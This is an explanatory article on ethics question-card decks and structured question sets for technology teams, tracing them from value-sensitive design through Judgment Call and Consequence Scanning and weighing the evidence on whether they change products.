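# Question cards and structured question sets for ethical reflection in technology teams: their origins in value-sensitive design and the evidence on their effects

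## Value-sensitive design and its question cards

A question card is a printed or on-screen card with a question, theme or role for a group to discuss. The cards come in decks, which software and AI teams use in meetings to raise ethical and social effects of a product that people seldom discuss when they are busy with features and deadlines. Other teams use a structured question set, a fixed list or sequence of questions that they work through with or without cards. Either way, the team hopes to find out who the product might harm or leave out while the design is still easy to change.

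The Envisioning Cards, a deck from the University of Washington, include a card titled "Changing Hands". It has a picture on one side and a theme and a short design activity on the other, and it belongs to the suit (a group of cards that share a theme) on the people a product affects. *Envisioning Cards* (2022), a page on a blog about responsible technology design, reproduces the deck's introduction, which includes similar questions, such as "What happens to the product after it's thrown away?" A team can't look up the answer and has to work it out in conversation, which may or may not change the product.

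The deck comes from value-sensitive design, a method that uses conceptual, empirical and technical investigations to account for human values in the design of technology. Many later decks and question sets borrow its concepts.

### The method

Batya Friedman and collaborators at the University of Washington developed value-sensitive design from the 1990s on. At first the name covered a loose family of projects. In a 1999 report on a National Science Foundation workshop, Friedman applied it to work by scholars who had probably never heard the term. Over the next few years it came to mean a specific set of procedures, and *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) gave the first full account of them. The paper defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which is broad enough to include a cup of tea in the morning,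 but it concentrates on values with moral weight, such as privacy, trust and autonomy. The working definition in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) also includes the words "with a focus on ethics and morality".

Value-sensitive design rests on a claim by Friedman and colleagues that a product's features make some values easier to act on and others harder, though the actual effects also depend on what users are trying to do. For example, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability in an office but makes privacy difficult. Design teams therefore have reason to think about values in advance, but they cannot predict every effect from the specification.

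In a conceptual investigation, researchers work out, mostly by thinking and reading, who the technology affects, which values are at stake, and what they mean by a word like "trust". In an empirical investigation, they study the people concerned, using interviews, surveys, experiments or any other social science method. In a technical investigation, they examine how the technology's existing mechanisms help or hinder a value, or build new ones that support it. Researchers move back and forth between the three. Throughout, they keep track of direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but are affected by it. The same person can be both, such as a planner who uses a city simulation at work and also lives with the roads that result from it.

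In Room with a View, one of the 2006 case studies, Peter Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues wanted to know whether a large screen with live video of the plaza outside could give people in interior offices some of the benefits of a window. They began with the psychological literature on nature, including a study in which surgical patients recovered better with a view of trees than of a brick wall. Based on this literature, they expected the screen to improve the health, mood and creativity of the office workers, who were the direct stakeholders. They also identified indirect stakeholders, the people walking across the plaza who would appear on the screen without knowing it.

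The researchers then studied both groups. In the laboratory, participants worked in an office with a real window, a screen covering the window, or a blank covering, while the researchers recorded their heart rate, gaze and performance on tasks. In early results, people looked at the screen as often as at the window, but when they looked for 30 seconds or more, they recovered better from mild stress with the real window. On the plaza, the team surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30 in depth. More women than men expressed concern about their privacy. This held whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it.

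Most of the technical work on Room with a View was still to come in 2006, but Friedman and colleagues describe the kind of choice it would involve. Some office video systems show blurred pictures and others show clear ones. Blurring protects the people in the picture but tells viewers less about who is around and what they are doing. The choice is an example of a value tension, here between the worker's well-being and the passer-by's privacy. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat most such tensions as constraints on the design, and to look for an option that respects both sides before accepting that one has to lose.

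Washington researchers later developed a procedure for choosing among options, called value dams and flows. The team first removes any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, then favours the remaining options that many people like. In the 2017 survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for removal at about 7 to 10 percent of stakeholders, and that the right threshold is an open research question. The procedure needs data from stakeholders, so a design team cannot carry it out just by talking among themselves.

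There is good evidence that the full method can change a product, at least when its inventors apply it. In an early project, Friedman and colleagues drew up criteria for informed consent and used them to examine how, between 1995 and 1999, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies, the small files through which a website recognises a returning visitor. Both browsers had improved, but both still accepted every cookie by default without telling new users. The team then modified the open-source Mozilla browser to show a colour-coded entry in a sidebar each time a site set a cookie. Clicking the entry opened the controls for that cookie. User tests during this work led the team to add another criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent start to accept or decline by rote. The project took conceptual analysis, programming and several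 rounds of evaluation, and a deck of cards covers only a small part of such work, chiefly the early questions about who is affected and how.

### The Envisioning Cards

Designers under pressure rarely have the time or money for a study of 750 passers-by, so members of the Washington lab looked for a quicker, cheaper method. They drew on urban planning, where people are used to thinking decades ahead, and on critical writing about how people use products in ways their designers never intended. In 2008 they published four "envisioning criteria": stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. The Envisioning Cards followed in 2011, with a suit for each criterion.

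The first edition was a box of 32 cards, three inches by five, with a three-minute sand timer and a small booklet. Four of the cards were blank so that a team could write its own for its project. The printed cards include "Indirect Stakeholders" in the stakeholders suit and "Perceptions of a Value" in the values suit. "Reappropriation" is in the time suit, which covers what happens to a product over the long run, and "Political Realities" is in the pervasiveness suit, which covers what follows when a technology spreads through a whole society.

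*Envisioning Cards* (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024) is a second edition of 42 cards. It merges the original deck with a supplement of 13 cards from 2018, which now forms a fifth suit, multi-lifespan. Those cards concern problems that nobody expects to solve within one human lifetime, such as recovery from genocide or the regrowth of old forests. The new edition keeps all the printed cards and their pictures but slightly rewords some cards. A few now give examples of non-human stakeholders, such as humpback whales and oceans. A single "Create your Own" card replaces the four blanks, and a team can use it to add to any suit or start a new one. The deck is free to download, and the university bookstore sells a printed set for $21.

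Friedman and David Hendry described the first uses of the cards at a conference on human-computer interaction in 2012, and Friedman and colleagues summarise three in the 2017 survey. In one, people with no design training used the cards to develop ideas for mobile phones that would help keep homeless young people safe. In another, participants in a professional workshop used them to anticipate the uses, benefits and harms of persuasion profiling, in which a company records what kinds of argument work on a particular person. In the third, the cards served as a guide to critical issues in an analysis of possible cloud computing systems. These uses demonstrate what a group can do with the cards, but none compared a group that had them with a group that did not.

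For several years, nearly every documented use of the cards took place in a classroom, at a conference workshop or in a project that included someone from the Washington lab. Their use has since spread. VSD Lab's *About VSD* mentions work on the design of national health care systems in East Africa, and TH Köln's *Design Methodology* (2019) describes a class at the technical university in Cologne. Two student teams there had spent a semester on the same design problem and already had solutions. For the exercise they mixed into three groups, picked at least one card from each suit and drew a revised design. Afterwards the students said that the cards had stimulated discussion, helped them consolidate their solution and made them more confident that they had considered the relevant aspects of the problem. That confidence is welcome if they had in fact considered them, but it may also lead a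 team to stop looking for what it has missed. TH Köln does not report which parts of the designs changed.

Daisy Yoo and colleagues (2013) tied the cards more closely to a design in progress. In their co-design sessions, homeless young people, staff from services for them, and police officers made paper and clay models of phones and phone services for safety. The researchers then introduced two kinds of prompts: stakeholder prompts, which were short stories about phones and safety that stakeholders had written earlier, and designer prompts, which were Envisioning Cards. After a prompt, the participants returned to their models and revised them if they thought it necessary. The design research lab UXP2 recommends the procedure, in its *Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, for teams of four or more with no design experience.

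Two features of this arrangement are relevant to whether cards change anything. The prompt arrives when a model already exists, so a participant who takes it seriously has something to alter, and an observer can compare the model before and after. Half of the prompts also come from people who live with the problem, so the session depends less on what a deck's designers thought of.

The Washington lab has since made decks for narrower purposes. VSD Lab's *Toolkits & creative works* lists the Security Cards, for thinking about threats to computer systems, and the Metaphor Cards, for information systems in international justice.

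### Cards for game designers

Values at Play, a project of the game designer Mary Flanagan at Dartmouth College and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum at New York University, produced a related deck as part of its study of how moral and political values get into video games. Nissenbaum had written with Friedman in the 1990s on bias in computer systems, and Values at Play shares with value-sensitive design the premise that designers build values into things whether they mean to or not. *Grow-A-Game* (Belman, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2011) describes the project's cards and five cases of their use.

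The Grow-A-Game deck has cards for values ("trust"), verbs that describe what players do ("nurturing"), existing games and social issues. People combine the cards into a design challenge, such as reworking the strategy game *Civilization* so that it deals with food politics and affirms equality. In simpler exercises, they draw a values card and either discuss how an existing game treats that value or design a new game around it.

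Belman and colleagues report that the exercise most often taught participants that a game's story and its rules can convey different values. An undergraduate who drew "Compassion" first thought of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, whose hero frees captive animals. After a class discussion, she noticed that he spends the levels grabbing rings and destroying robots, and frees the animals only at the end. Another student wanted players to feel empathy for immigrant taxi drivers in New York. He knew that players skip filmed scenes, so he built the drivers' difficulties into the rules. Words drop out of a passenger's instructions according to the driver's first language, and a driver who gets lost loses the tip or the fare.

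The cards also played a part in a finished game, *Layoff*, a puzzle from Flanagan's laboratory in which the player, as corporate management, lines up matching workers to fire them. When the financial crisis came during development, the team wanted to shift attention to the people losing their jobs. They brainstormed with the cards, settled on empathy, and gave each worker a short biography that appears when the player selects that worker. In later research on the game, many players read the biographies and agonised over each move, while others ignored them and matched tiles.

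A card session can contribute to a feature of a released product, but it is harder to tell how much of the credit belongs to the cards. Belman and colleagues made the deck themselves and picked cases in which an exercise had resonated with participants or led to an interesting design. The *Layoff* team had already decided to change direction before they used the cards, which helped them turn a vague aim into a definite one. In one of the courses, the assignment required students to affirm or challenge a value in their final project, which a company team with a shipping date doesn't have to do.

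### Whose values, which values, and on what grounds

The main objections to value-sensitive design concern its foundations, and most of them apply to the cards as well. The objection that has probably drawn the most comment is about universal values. Friedman and colleagues wrote in 2006 that people everywhere hold certain values but express them differently. For example, Inuit families in an igloo have conventions that secure some privacy without separate rooms. Alan Borning, a co-author of that paper, later came to think this was a mistake of emphasis. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), he and Michael Muller warned that a belief in universal values has at times led one group to see itself as the keeper of those values and impose them on others. They also thought the claim had put people off the method. They proposed that researchers should be free to take their own position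 on whether values are universal, should say more about who they are, and should give participants a stronger voice in what they publish.

The 2006 paper offers a partial reply by presenting universality as an empirical finding from psychology and anthropology and claiming it for only some values. Later practice offers a more useful answer. Friedman and colleagues now tell designers to state their background and position at the outset. They give the example of a project on the Rwanda genocide tribunal, whose members set out where each part of the team came from and what experience it brought. Designers should also give reasons for including some stakeholder groups and leaving out others.

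They should also distinguish between their own values, those of the stakeholders, and those the project has publicly committed to supporting. For example, the designers of UrbanSim, a simulation of land use and transport for city planning, leaned towards environmental protection, but the project had committed to treating all sides fairly. They therefore scheduled regular design reviews to check that their sympathies were not influencing the design. Treating modes of transport fairly also meant representing walking, which requires a much finer map grid than driving does.

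A software team that draws the "Indirect Stakeholders" card will name the groups its members can imagine and guess what those groups care about. Friedman and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of analysis, then confirming or correcting it through research with the people concerned. A team that stops after the card session has done only the first of these steps.

A second objection concerns lists of values, such as the 2006 paper's table of 13 that often matter in system design, from human welfare to calmness (an earlier version had 12). In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued that such a list gives extra weight to values that researchers have already studied and can lead an investigator to miss others. They preferred to begin with the people affected, and had participants take photographs and talk about them so that they could steer the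 interview towards what mattered to them.

Friedman and colleagues had called their table a heuristic and acknowledged that it was incomplete. By 2017 they also conceded that people can misuse a list to favour the listed values over others that are equally important, though they thought a list gets designers started quickly and helps make the subject respectable in workplaces where nobody normally raises it. Borning and Muller thought that prompts like the Envisioning Cards were an improvement on a prescriptive list and might even reduce the risk of overlooking something, especially where there is no time for research. But they wanted readers to know who had written the prompts, in this case Western, upper-middle-class academics.

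A deck is still a list, so it can leave out values that matter. The makers of both decks seem to have seen this problem, since both include blank cards. Belman and colleagues say openly that they drew on the literature of ethics and the founding documents of liberal democracies, such as the United States Constitution, and they accept that "autonomy" may resonate more with Americans than with people in more collectivist societies. Blank cards are a modest remedy because they help teams that already suspect something is missing, and Le Dantec and colleagues were worried about teams that don't notice the gap.

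The third objection is that the method has no ethical theory behind it. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), Noëmi Manders-Huits pointed out that if a value is whatever people consider important, designers cannot tell a moral claim from a preference and have no principled basis for deciding which should prevail. Anders Albrechtslund had argued more sharply in 2007 that without a commitment to some ethical theory, a designer could use the method to serve Nazi values. Manders-Huits proposed that designers choose an ethical theory and state it openly.

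Friedman and Kahn had argued in 2003 that different values rest on different kinds of theory. In their view, a duty not to deceive people holds for everyone, and designers must respect it. Warmth and friendliness count as moral only under a theory of good character, and designers may choose whether to support them. This ranks values roughly but does not settle what to do when two obligations conflict. Some researchers have followed Manders-Huits's advice and added a theory suited to their subject, such as the ethics of care for hospital robots or just war theory for a weapons control system. *What is Design for Values?*, from Delft Design for Values, describes a related Dutch approach whose method includes examining whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable, as well as whether people will accept the product.

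This third objection may be the most practical one for a team using cards. Cards help people find tensions, but someone eventually has to settle them. The procedure of dams and flows does this by counting strong objections. Counting does not distinguish people who dislike a feature from people it would injure, so with a threshold of 7 to 10 percent, a serious harm to a smaller group could go unnoticed.

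## How a card or question session works

A group using a deck has to decide which card to read, who answers first and what to do with the answers. Some designers leave these decisions to the group, and others plan the meeting step by step. The Tarot Cards of Tech, from the design company Artefact, are mostly a set of good questions. Microsoft's Judgment Call is a role-playing game with rules. Consequence Scanning, from the British think tank Doteveryone, is a timed meeting that should end with a list of tasks and a person responsible for each.

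### The Tarot Cards of Tech

In May 2018, Kadlec, in *The Tarot Cards Of Tech*, recommended Artefact's deck of the same name as a set of questions to answer before building any new technology. Each card has a character and one or more provocations. The Backstabber, for instance, has the question "What could cause people to lose trust in your product?" Artefact's *The Tarot Cards of Tech* mentions the themes of scale, usage, and equity and access. The company hopes the cards will bring out missed opportunities as well as harms.

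Trend Hunter's *Thought-Provoking Tarot Card Designs* quotes the question from the deck that shows the theme of scale most clearly: "What happens when 100 million people use your product?" A fault that affects one user in 10,000 will probably not turn up in a trial with 500 people, but it will affect 10,000 people if the product has 100 million users. Developers who think about their product one user at a time can easily miss this, and one question on a card may be enough to bring it up.

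Artefact suggests taking the cards to a brainstorm or team meeting to start a conversation, and leaves the rest to the team. This makes the deck easy to try, since a team can draw one card in the last ten minutes of a meeting it had already planned. But the team also has to decide whether to write anything down, and if nobody does, the session may produce only a conversation.

### Judgment Call

Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy (2019), in *Judgment Call the Game*, combined value-sensitive design with design fiction, in which people write or make things from an imagined future to think about it. In their game, the fiction is a product review. The game came out of Microsoft's Ethics & Society group, whose leader explained in the company's *Responsible innovation* that many people instinctively avoid conflict, but responsible design often depends on a difficult conversation. A game can make that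 conversation feel safer because a player who criticises the product is only playing a part.

UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game* outlines a session in which the team first chooses a product, real or fictional. They list its direct and indirect stakeholders, as well as excluded stakeholders, who cannot use it at all. Each player then draws a stakeholder card, an ethical principle card and a rating card, plus one more card that depends on a wild card from the start of the game. Players write reviews to match their cards, then share the reviews and discuss the results. The principles are those Microsoft has adopted for AI: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability.

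Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) built an online version of the game for students, described in *Ethics Training Agents*, and kept the original timings. Players spend 10 to 15 minutes listing stakeholders, then another 10 to 15 writing one or two reviews each. Before writing a review, a player imagines the product's possible features and then how the stakeholder would experience them. The group then spends 10 to 15 minutes picking out the most pressing problems and a final 10 to 15 looking for solutions. To narrow down the ideas, they ask which have the most impact, which are the most problematic, which could already do harm and which keep coming up. In the original game, players finish by choosing a single best solution.

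IoF2020, a European project on smart farming, made a farming version called Review Break for groups of three to eight. The sample reviews in its *Review Break Game Rules* illustrate what players write. They concern sensors that track the position and temperature of wine in transit. A transport company is pleased that the winery has promised not to keep the company's location data after a delivery is complete. A small wine trader complains that the system is too expensive and that it reveals more problems in transit than before, which he has no time to deal with. A developer might well not think of this last complaint, since the system is meant to reveal more problems.

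The rating card matters because, without it, most players would probably write an angry review for a victim and a happy one for a customer. A random draw can produce a hacker who gives five stars, and IoF2020 explains that such a hacker is delighted by the chance to break into the system.

Microsoft presented Judgment Call as a way to exercise the moral imagination and warned that it does not replace user research. The same toolkit included Community Jury, in which people affected by a technology meet the product team, hear from its experts and work with them on solutions. Microsoft recommended allowing at least an hour and a half to three hours for a Community Jury session. Judgment Call is quicker and needs nobody from outside the company, but the players have to invent all the complaints themselves.

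IoF2020 says the group wins if it has rich discussions and considers next steps, so a team can win without changing its product. Accounts of what companies did after playing would therefore be useful. The OECD lists the game as *Responsible innovation toolkit* in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and invites users to submit their experience, but the entry has no submissions.

### An invented round of Judgment Call

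The following example is invented. Four people at a small company are building software that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads the CVs it has received, and the software scores each one so that a recruiter can start from the top. The team lists recruiters and hiring managers as direct stakeholders. Applicants are indirect stakeholders, since they never touch the software. Under excluded stakeholders, someone writes down recruiters who use a screen reader, because the results page doesn't work with one. Leaving out the wild card, the players draw these hands:

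| Player | Stakeholder | Principle | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product manager | Recruiter | Transparency | 3 stars |
| Engineer | Applicant returning to work | Fairness | 2 stars |
| Designer | Recruiter with a screen reader | Inclusion | 1 star |
| Salesperson | Hiring manager | Reliability and safety | 5 stars |

The engineer thinks of a feature, the part of the score that rewards recent experience, and then of someone it might hurt. She writes:

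> I ran payroll for eleven years, then spent three years looking after my father. Since March I have applied for nine jobs at firms that use this software, and none has phoned. My friend has half my experience and got two interviews. I gave it two stars because the rejections come fast.

After a colleague reads this aloud, the product manager objects that the software does not look for gaps in employment. The engineer answers that it does count the months since a person's last job, but she doesn't know how much this affects the ranking, and neither does anyone else. The team can now turn its general worry about fairness into a specific check, which it adds to its backlog, the list of unscheduled work: take 500 old CVs, change the dates to close any gaps, score them again and report how far each applicant moves in the ranking. The engineer takes on the task and promises a result before the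 next release.

In the salesperson's positive review, a hiring manager who used to read 200 CVs for every job now reads the top ten and has never regretted a hire. The designer points out that the manager no longer looks at the other 190, so he would never find out if the software had ranked a good applicant too low. The salesperson replies that customers pay to read fewer CVs. Everyone agrees that the designer's point is serious, and someone writes "over-reliance?" on the whiteboard, but the hour ends without anyone taking responsibility for it, and someone wipes the board a week later.

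The concern about over-reliance may well be the more important of the two. The career gap became a task because one person in the room knew the code and could say what to check, whereas over-reliance concerns how customers behave and how the company sells its product. Even the career-gap task may lead to no change, because a customer's request could delay it for months, or the test could find a large effect that employers turn out to want. The team has also only guessed at what a returning applicant minds most. A real one might be angriest that nobody told her software was ranking her, but no player drew an applicant card together with the transparency card.

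### Consequence Scanning

Doteveryone designed Consequence Scanning for agile development, in which a team plans and builds software in short cycles with regular meetings. *Consequence Scanning* recommends holding a session when the team first conceives a product, when it plans its future and when it creates a feature. The team answers three questions. What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature? Which positive consequences do we want to focus on? Which consequences do we want to mitigate?

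Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure* divides the meeting into a phase for ideas and a phase for action. The organiser explains the focus and puts the intended consequences on the wall. Everyone answers the opening question in silence, drawing on their own expertise and experience, then posts their notes and groups similar ones. A second quiet period lets people add consequences that others' notes have brought to mind.

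In the action phase, the team sorts the consequences into "act", "influence" and "monitor". It takes direct responsibility for those under "act", tries to affect the result of those under "influence", and undertakes to learn more about those under "monitor". Safety Tech Innovation Network's *Consequence Scanning* summarises a talk in which Sam Brown, who created the method at Doteveryone, explained these categories. Participants then answer the remaining two questions by voting with dots on the notes, all at the same time. Finally, they discuss what the consequences they can act on mean for the product, look for quick wins and assign responsibilities. The log of answers goes into the backlog and the team's planning sessions. Brown advised never letting a session run past 45 minutes to an hour.

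Brown's audience tried the method on an imaginary online game for children, with a new feature that lets players post photos of themselves with their high scores on social media. They listed an online community and interest from investors and advertisers as intended consequences. They also listed unintended consequences, including the need to moderate every image, the danger from predators and the later use of the children's data. A team that took the exercise seriously would have learned before writing any code that the feature needed a moderation service.

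Advertisers' interest also shows why a team should examine the consequences it intends as well as those it does not. mySociety's *What is consequence scanning* notes that intended consequences are not always good. mySociety had long experience with websites where people report problems by placing a pin on a map, and saw that it needed to take more care when the reports would be about people rather than things. It used a version of consequence scanning adapted by Connected Places Catapult, another British organisation.

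Doteveryone's account of the method in Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* includes the lesson that discussion alone is no longer enough. Sorting by what the people present can do is a sensible answer, because a team is unlikely to solve a problem it has no power over. But a severe harm may end up under "monitor" while the team spends its time on a minor one under "act". In the invented round above, over-reliance would probably have gone under "influence" and received less attention in the final discussion, which concentrates on "act".

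Dot voting has a similar drawback. If one person in a team of eight sees a danger to a small group of users but doesn't convince the others, that danger gets few votes. In contrast, the Washington procedure of value dams and flows can rule an option out because of a few strong objections.

### The choices behind the tools

Doteveryone's opening question is general enough to use for products as different as a tax website and a dating app. It names no particular harm, so a team can raise harms that aren't on any list. But the team can also answer with concerns it already had. Doteveryone seems to have foreseen this, because the kit includes further prompts and case studies of unintended consequences.

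*How to assess whether your service is ethical* (2025), from Britain's Ministry of Justice, introduces a more specific tool. Teams start from predefined risks and work out how their service might lead to each one. They also give scores on a scale that the ministry adjusted to avoid neutral results. A team that uses such a list will at least consider everything on it, but may not look any further. Le Dantec and colleagues made the same complaint about lists of values. The ministry suggests using both methods at different stages of a project, which seems to me like good design, though it doubles the number of meetings.

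Very general tools also leave more work to their users. In *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025) studied the Data Ethics Canvas, a question set from the Open Data Institute. They argue that its versatility can help people with different approaches to data understand one another. But guidance was limited and users faced obstacles in their organisations, so individuals carried much of the responsibility for making it useful.

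Random draws make people consider a view they would not have chosen, and they spare a player from having to explain why she brought the subject up. But with seven stakeholders and six principles there are 42 possible pairs, and four players who write two reviews each will cover at most eight, so the most important pair for the product may never come up. A fixed sequence like Doteveryone's takes every team through every step, though a team that repeats it often may start to give the same answers. *Ethics Litmus Tests*, a deck from a project called debias.ai, allows a compromise, since the group can either draw a card at random or choose a relevant one beforehand.

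Many designers have people write before they speak. According to Murray Design Playbook's *Consequence Scanning*, silent writing removes the barriers that seniority creates. In Review Break, one player collects the reviews, shuffles them and hands them out again to be read aloud, so whoever wrote a harsh review may not have to read it. Seo and colleagues also control the order of speaking. Anyone who wants to speak presses a button within 15 seconds, and the software puts those people in random order. This protects quieter members but probably makes the conversation stiffer, because someone with a good reply may have to wait several turns to give it.

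Someone has to keep time and notice who has not spoken. In the original Judgment Call, one of the players does this at no extra cost, but that player also works on the product and may want the discussion to go a certain way. An outside facilitator has less stake in the outcome and usually more practice, but costs more. Salesforce's *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop* pairs a facilitator with a product manager or team leader, who presumably knows what the team can promise.

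Seo and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, as the facilitator because good facilitation is hard to provide for many student groups at once. When the model summarised a whole discussion in one go, it left out some ideas and made up others. It did better when it went through the ideas one at a time and added an entry only if it found no similar one. The researchers still kept a trained person on hand during the sessions.

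Teams also have to choose between discussing their own product and an invented one. According to IoF2020, the game has more impact when teams discuss their own. An invented product is good for learning the method or practising criticism, because nobody needs to defend it. Seo and colleagues, for example, gave their students a camera lens from the television series *Black Mirror*. The practice may help later, but an invented product has no backlog where the team can add its concerns, so the team will have to hold another session to improve its own product.

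Of the choices in running a session, how to keep a written record most directly affects whether a product changes. Doteveryone asks for a log with a named person for each task. IoF2020 suggests only that the group could give its review cards to whoever is responsible for further development. A developer may remember a vivid review longer than a line in a spreadsheet, but the review does not specify what to do. Records can also make companies nervous. The newsletter Platformer notes that staff documents describing a product's risks may create legal trouble for the company if they come up in a lawsuit. A team that knows this may speak freely but write little down, which leaves it less to work from the next week.

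### What became of the tools

Microsoft's Ethics & Society group was at its largest in 2020, with roughly 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that Microsoft transferred most of the members to other parts of the company in October 2022, leaving about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the group that the company's leaders were pressing him to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. When a member asked him to reconsider, he declined, but he said that the group was evolving and not going away. Microsoft eliminated it on 6 March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 employees across the company.

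Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules. The company told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in that office and in product teams who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. A former employee said that people used to read the office's principles without knowing how to apply them, and that the group's job had been to show them how.

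One of the group's last projects concerned Bing Image Creator, which generates images from written descriptions. In a 2022 memo, the group warned that anyone could imitate an artist's style by typing the artist's name. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes. There is no sign that the memo came from a card session, but it identified a specific harm and proposed specific remedies, which is the most a good session can produce. The group still did not have the power to decide whether Microsoft adopted them.

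Judgment Call outlasted the group for a while, and in October 2024 Microsoft still listed it first in the online toolkit. By July 2025 Microsoft had removed both the game and Community Jury from that page, and neither was back in May 2026. The page still covers harms modeling, a framework that product teams use to examine how a technology could injure people or infringe their rights. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Judgment Call* (2022), still listed the game as "Active" in July 2026, but it links to the game's old Microsoft address. Other people's versions, such as the one by Seo and colleagues, have kept the idea in use.

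The Tarot Cards of Tech were still free to download in May 2026, in Dutch, English, French, German and Spanish. Artefact no longer sells the printed decks it offered to raise money for the Technology Access Foundation. The deck needs little maintenance because it has so few instructions, and its question about 100 million users is still as useful as it was in 2018.

Doteveryone closed in May 2020, and the Open Data Institute (2020) took over Consequence Scanning, with plans to combine it with its own toolkits and offer training. In *Next generation of data ethics tools* (2021), the institute promised to build in what it had learned from the makers and users of such tools. It is unclear whether the institute still maintains the method, and Doteveryone's page still describes the manual as "Version 1". Salesforce teaches the method in *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts*, a training course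 that was online in March 2026, and says that its own teams use it.

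## Arguments that questions change products, and arguments against

A card changes a product only if someone notices a concern and says it aloud, the team records it, someone with authority gives it time, and the team then makes the change. In the invented round of Judgment Call, the concern about career gaps got as far as the backlog, but the team wrote the one about over-reliance only on a whiteboard, which someone wiped a week later.

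A team can do fairly well at every step and still change very little. If each of the five steps succeeds 60% of the time, about 8% of concerns (0.6⁵) lead to a change in the product. The table compares this team with another whose members are much better at raising concerns but have little influence over the schedule. The numbers for both teams are invented, and each team starts with 1,000 concerns that somebody could notice.

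| Step | Team A: success rate | Team A: concerns left | Team B: success rate | Team B: concerns left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices | 60% | 600 | 90% | 900 |
| Someone says it aloud | 60% | 360 | 90% | 810 |
| The team records it | 60% | 216 | 90% | 729 |
| Someone with authority gives it time | 60% | 130 | 10% | 73 |
| The product changes | 60% | 78 | 60% | 44 |

Evidence that a deck gets people talking is weak evidence that it changes what they build. Team B raises 810 concerns in its meetings and makes 44 changes to its product, while Team A raises 360 concerns and makes 78 changes. A researcher who only sat in on the meetings would probably recommend Team B's cards, even though Team A made more changes.

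This calculation simplifies how real teams work. The rates affect one another, because people who see managers ignore concerns will probably raise fewer. Teams fix some problems without most of the steps, as when an engineer fixes a flaw in her own code without telling anyone. The count also treats all concerns as equal, though 44 serious changes would be better than 78 trivial ones. A deck's effect includes only the changes that the team would not have made without it.

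### Noticing a concern during the work

One argument for question cards comes from Donald Schön, who studied how architects and other professionals think. He was interested in reflection both afterwards and during the work, while a person can still change the result. Shilton and Anderson, in *Blended, not Bossy*, quote his description of design as "a reflective conversation with the situation". A designer draws something, sees an unintended consequence, and revises the drawing. A question about indirect stakeholders at that moment may lead her to see a different consequence, when responding to it requires only a new drawing.

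This argument supports some card sessions better than others. A team that discusses its product in a meeting room without a sketch or prototype is not doing what Schön described. The co-design sessions by Yoo and colleagues came closer because participants already had a model to alter. Doteveryone also tries to time its sessions well by tying them to stages of the work. The argument would be weaker if designers who received a question halfway through their work revised it no more than designers who kept working without one. Even if the argument holds, it covers only noticing and the changes a designer can make on her own.

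Katie Shilton, an information scientist at the University of Maryland, studied whole teams. She uses the term "values levers" for development practices that open new conversations about values and build agreement that those values matter to the design. Her main example is a laboratory in Los Angeles where she worked from 2007 to 2010 with about 20 computer scientists and statisticians. They were building systems to collect personal data through mobile phones. As in many laboratories, the developers tested prototypes on themselves. When they had to hand over their own locations and answer questions about their eating and sleeping, they realised how much someone could infer about them. This helped the group agree on privacy as a design principle.

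In her dissertation on the laboratory, *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies*, Shilton describes how the team then turned privacy, consent, equity and forgetting into technical features. In this case, conversations about values affected the product.

It is less clear that a deck of cards would have done the same. The levers were mostly ordinary parts of the work, such as testing a prototype or having a statistician on the team. Shilton and Anderson think the most successful ones helped developers imagine their technology in a real social setting. In a later project to redesign the Internet's basic protocol, for example, the developers discussed cars that exchange data over a limited connection. Deciding which data was most important to send led them to talk about equity. A stakeholder card can't give a developer the experience of handing over her own sleep records,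 though it could plausibly start a conversation like the one about equity.

The laboratory also had unusually favourable conditions. At least three of its project leaders used persuasion, authority and control over funding to influence the ethics of the research, and the leadership required an ethics check before anyone used the equipment. Shilton was there to raise questions about values. The leaders had already decided to give such concerns time, a step where many company teams probably struggle. If the same practices produced plenty of discussion but no new features under indifferent managers, that would show that values levers depend on sympathetic leaders.

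Even in this laboratory, some procedures worked badly. Students treated applications to the university's research ethics board as paperwork and left much of the writing to a member of staff. One student lost respect for the board when it approved what he considered the laboratory's most invasive project and objected only to how the team stored a form. People answering the questions in a deck also have to believe that whoever wrote them understands the work.

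### What noticing involves

"Noticing" covers several activities, which research on other professions helps to separate. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports a review by Boyd and Shilton of 108 studies of ethical sensitivity in fields such as nursing, accounting and teaching. They divide ethical sensitivity into recognition, particularisation and judgment. Recognition is seeing that a task has an ethical side. Particularisation is working out the details of the situation, including who is involved, what the options are and whose responsibility it is. Judgment is deciding what to do.

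The engineer in the invented round went through all three. She recognised a possible unfairness, traced it to one part of the score, and decided to run a test. Boyd and Shilton treat card sets as cues for recognition. If they are right, a deck helps mainly at the start, and the team has to supply the technical and social knowledge to turn a general worry into something it can check. But some tools, such as Judgment Call with its invented reviews, also try to help with particularisation.

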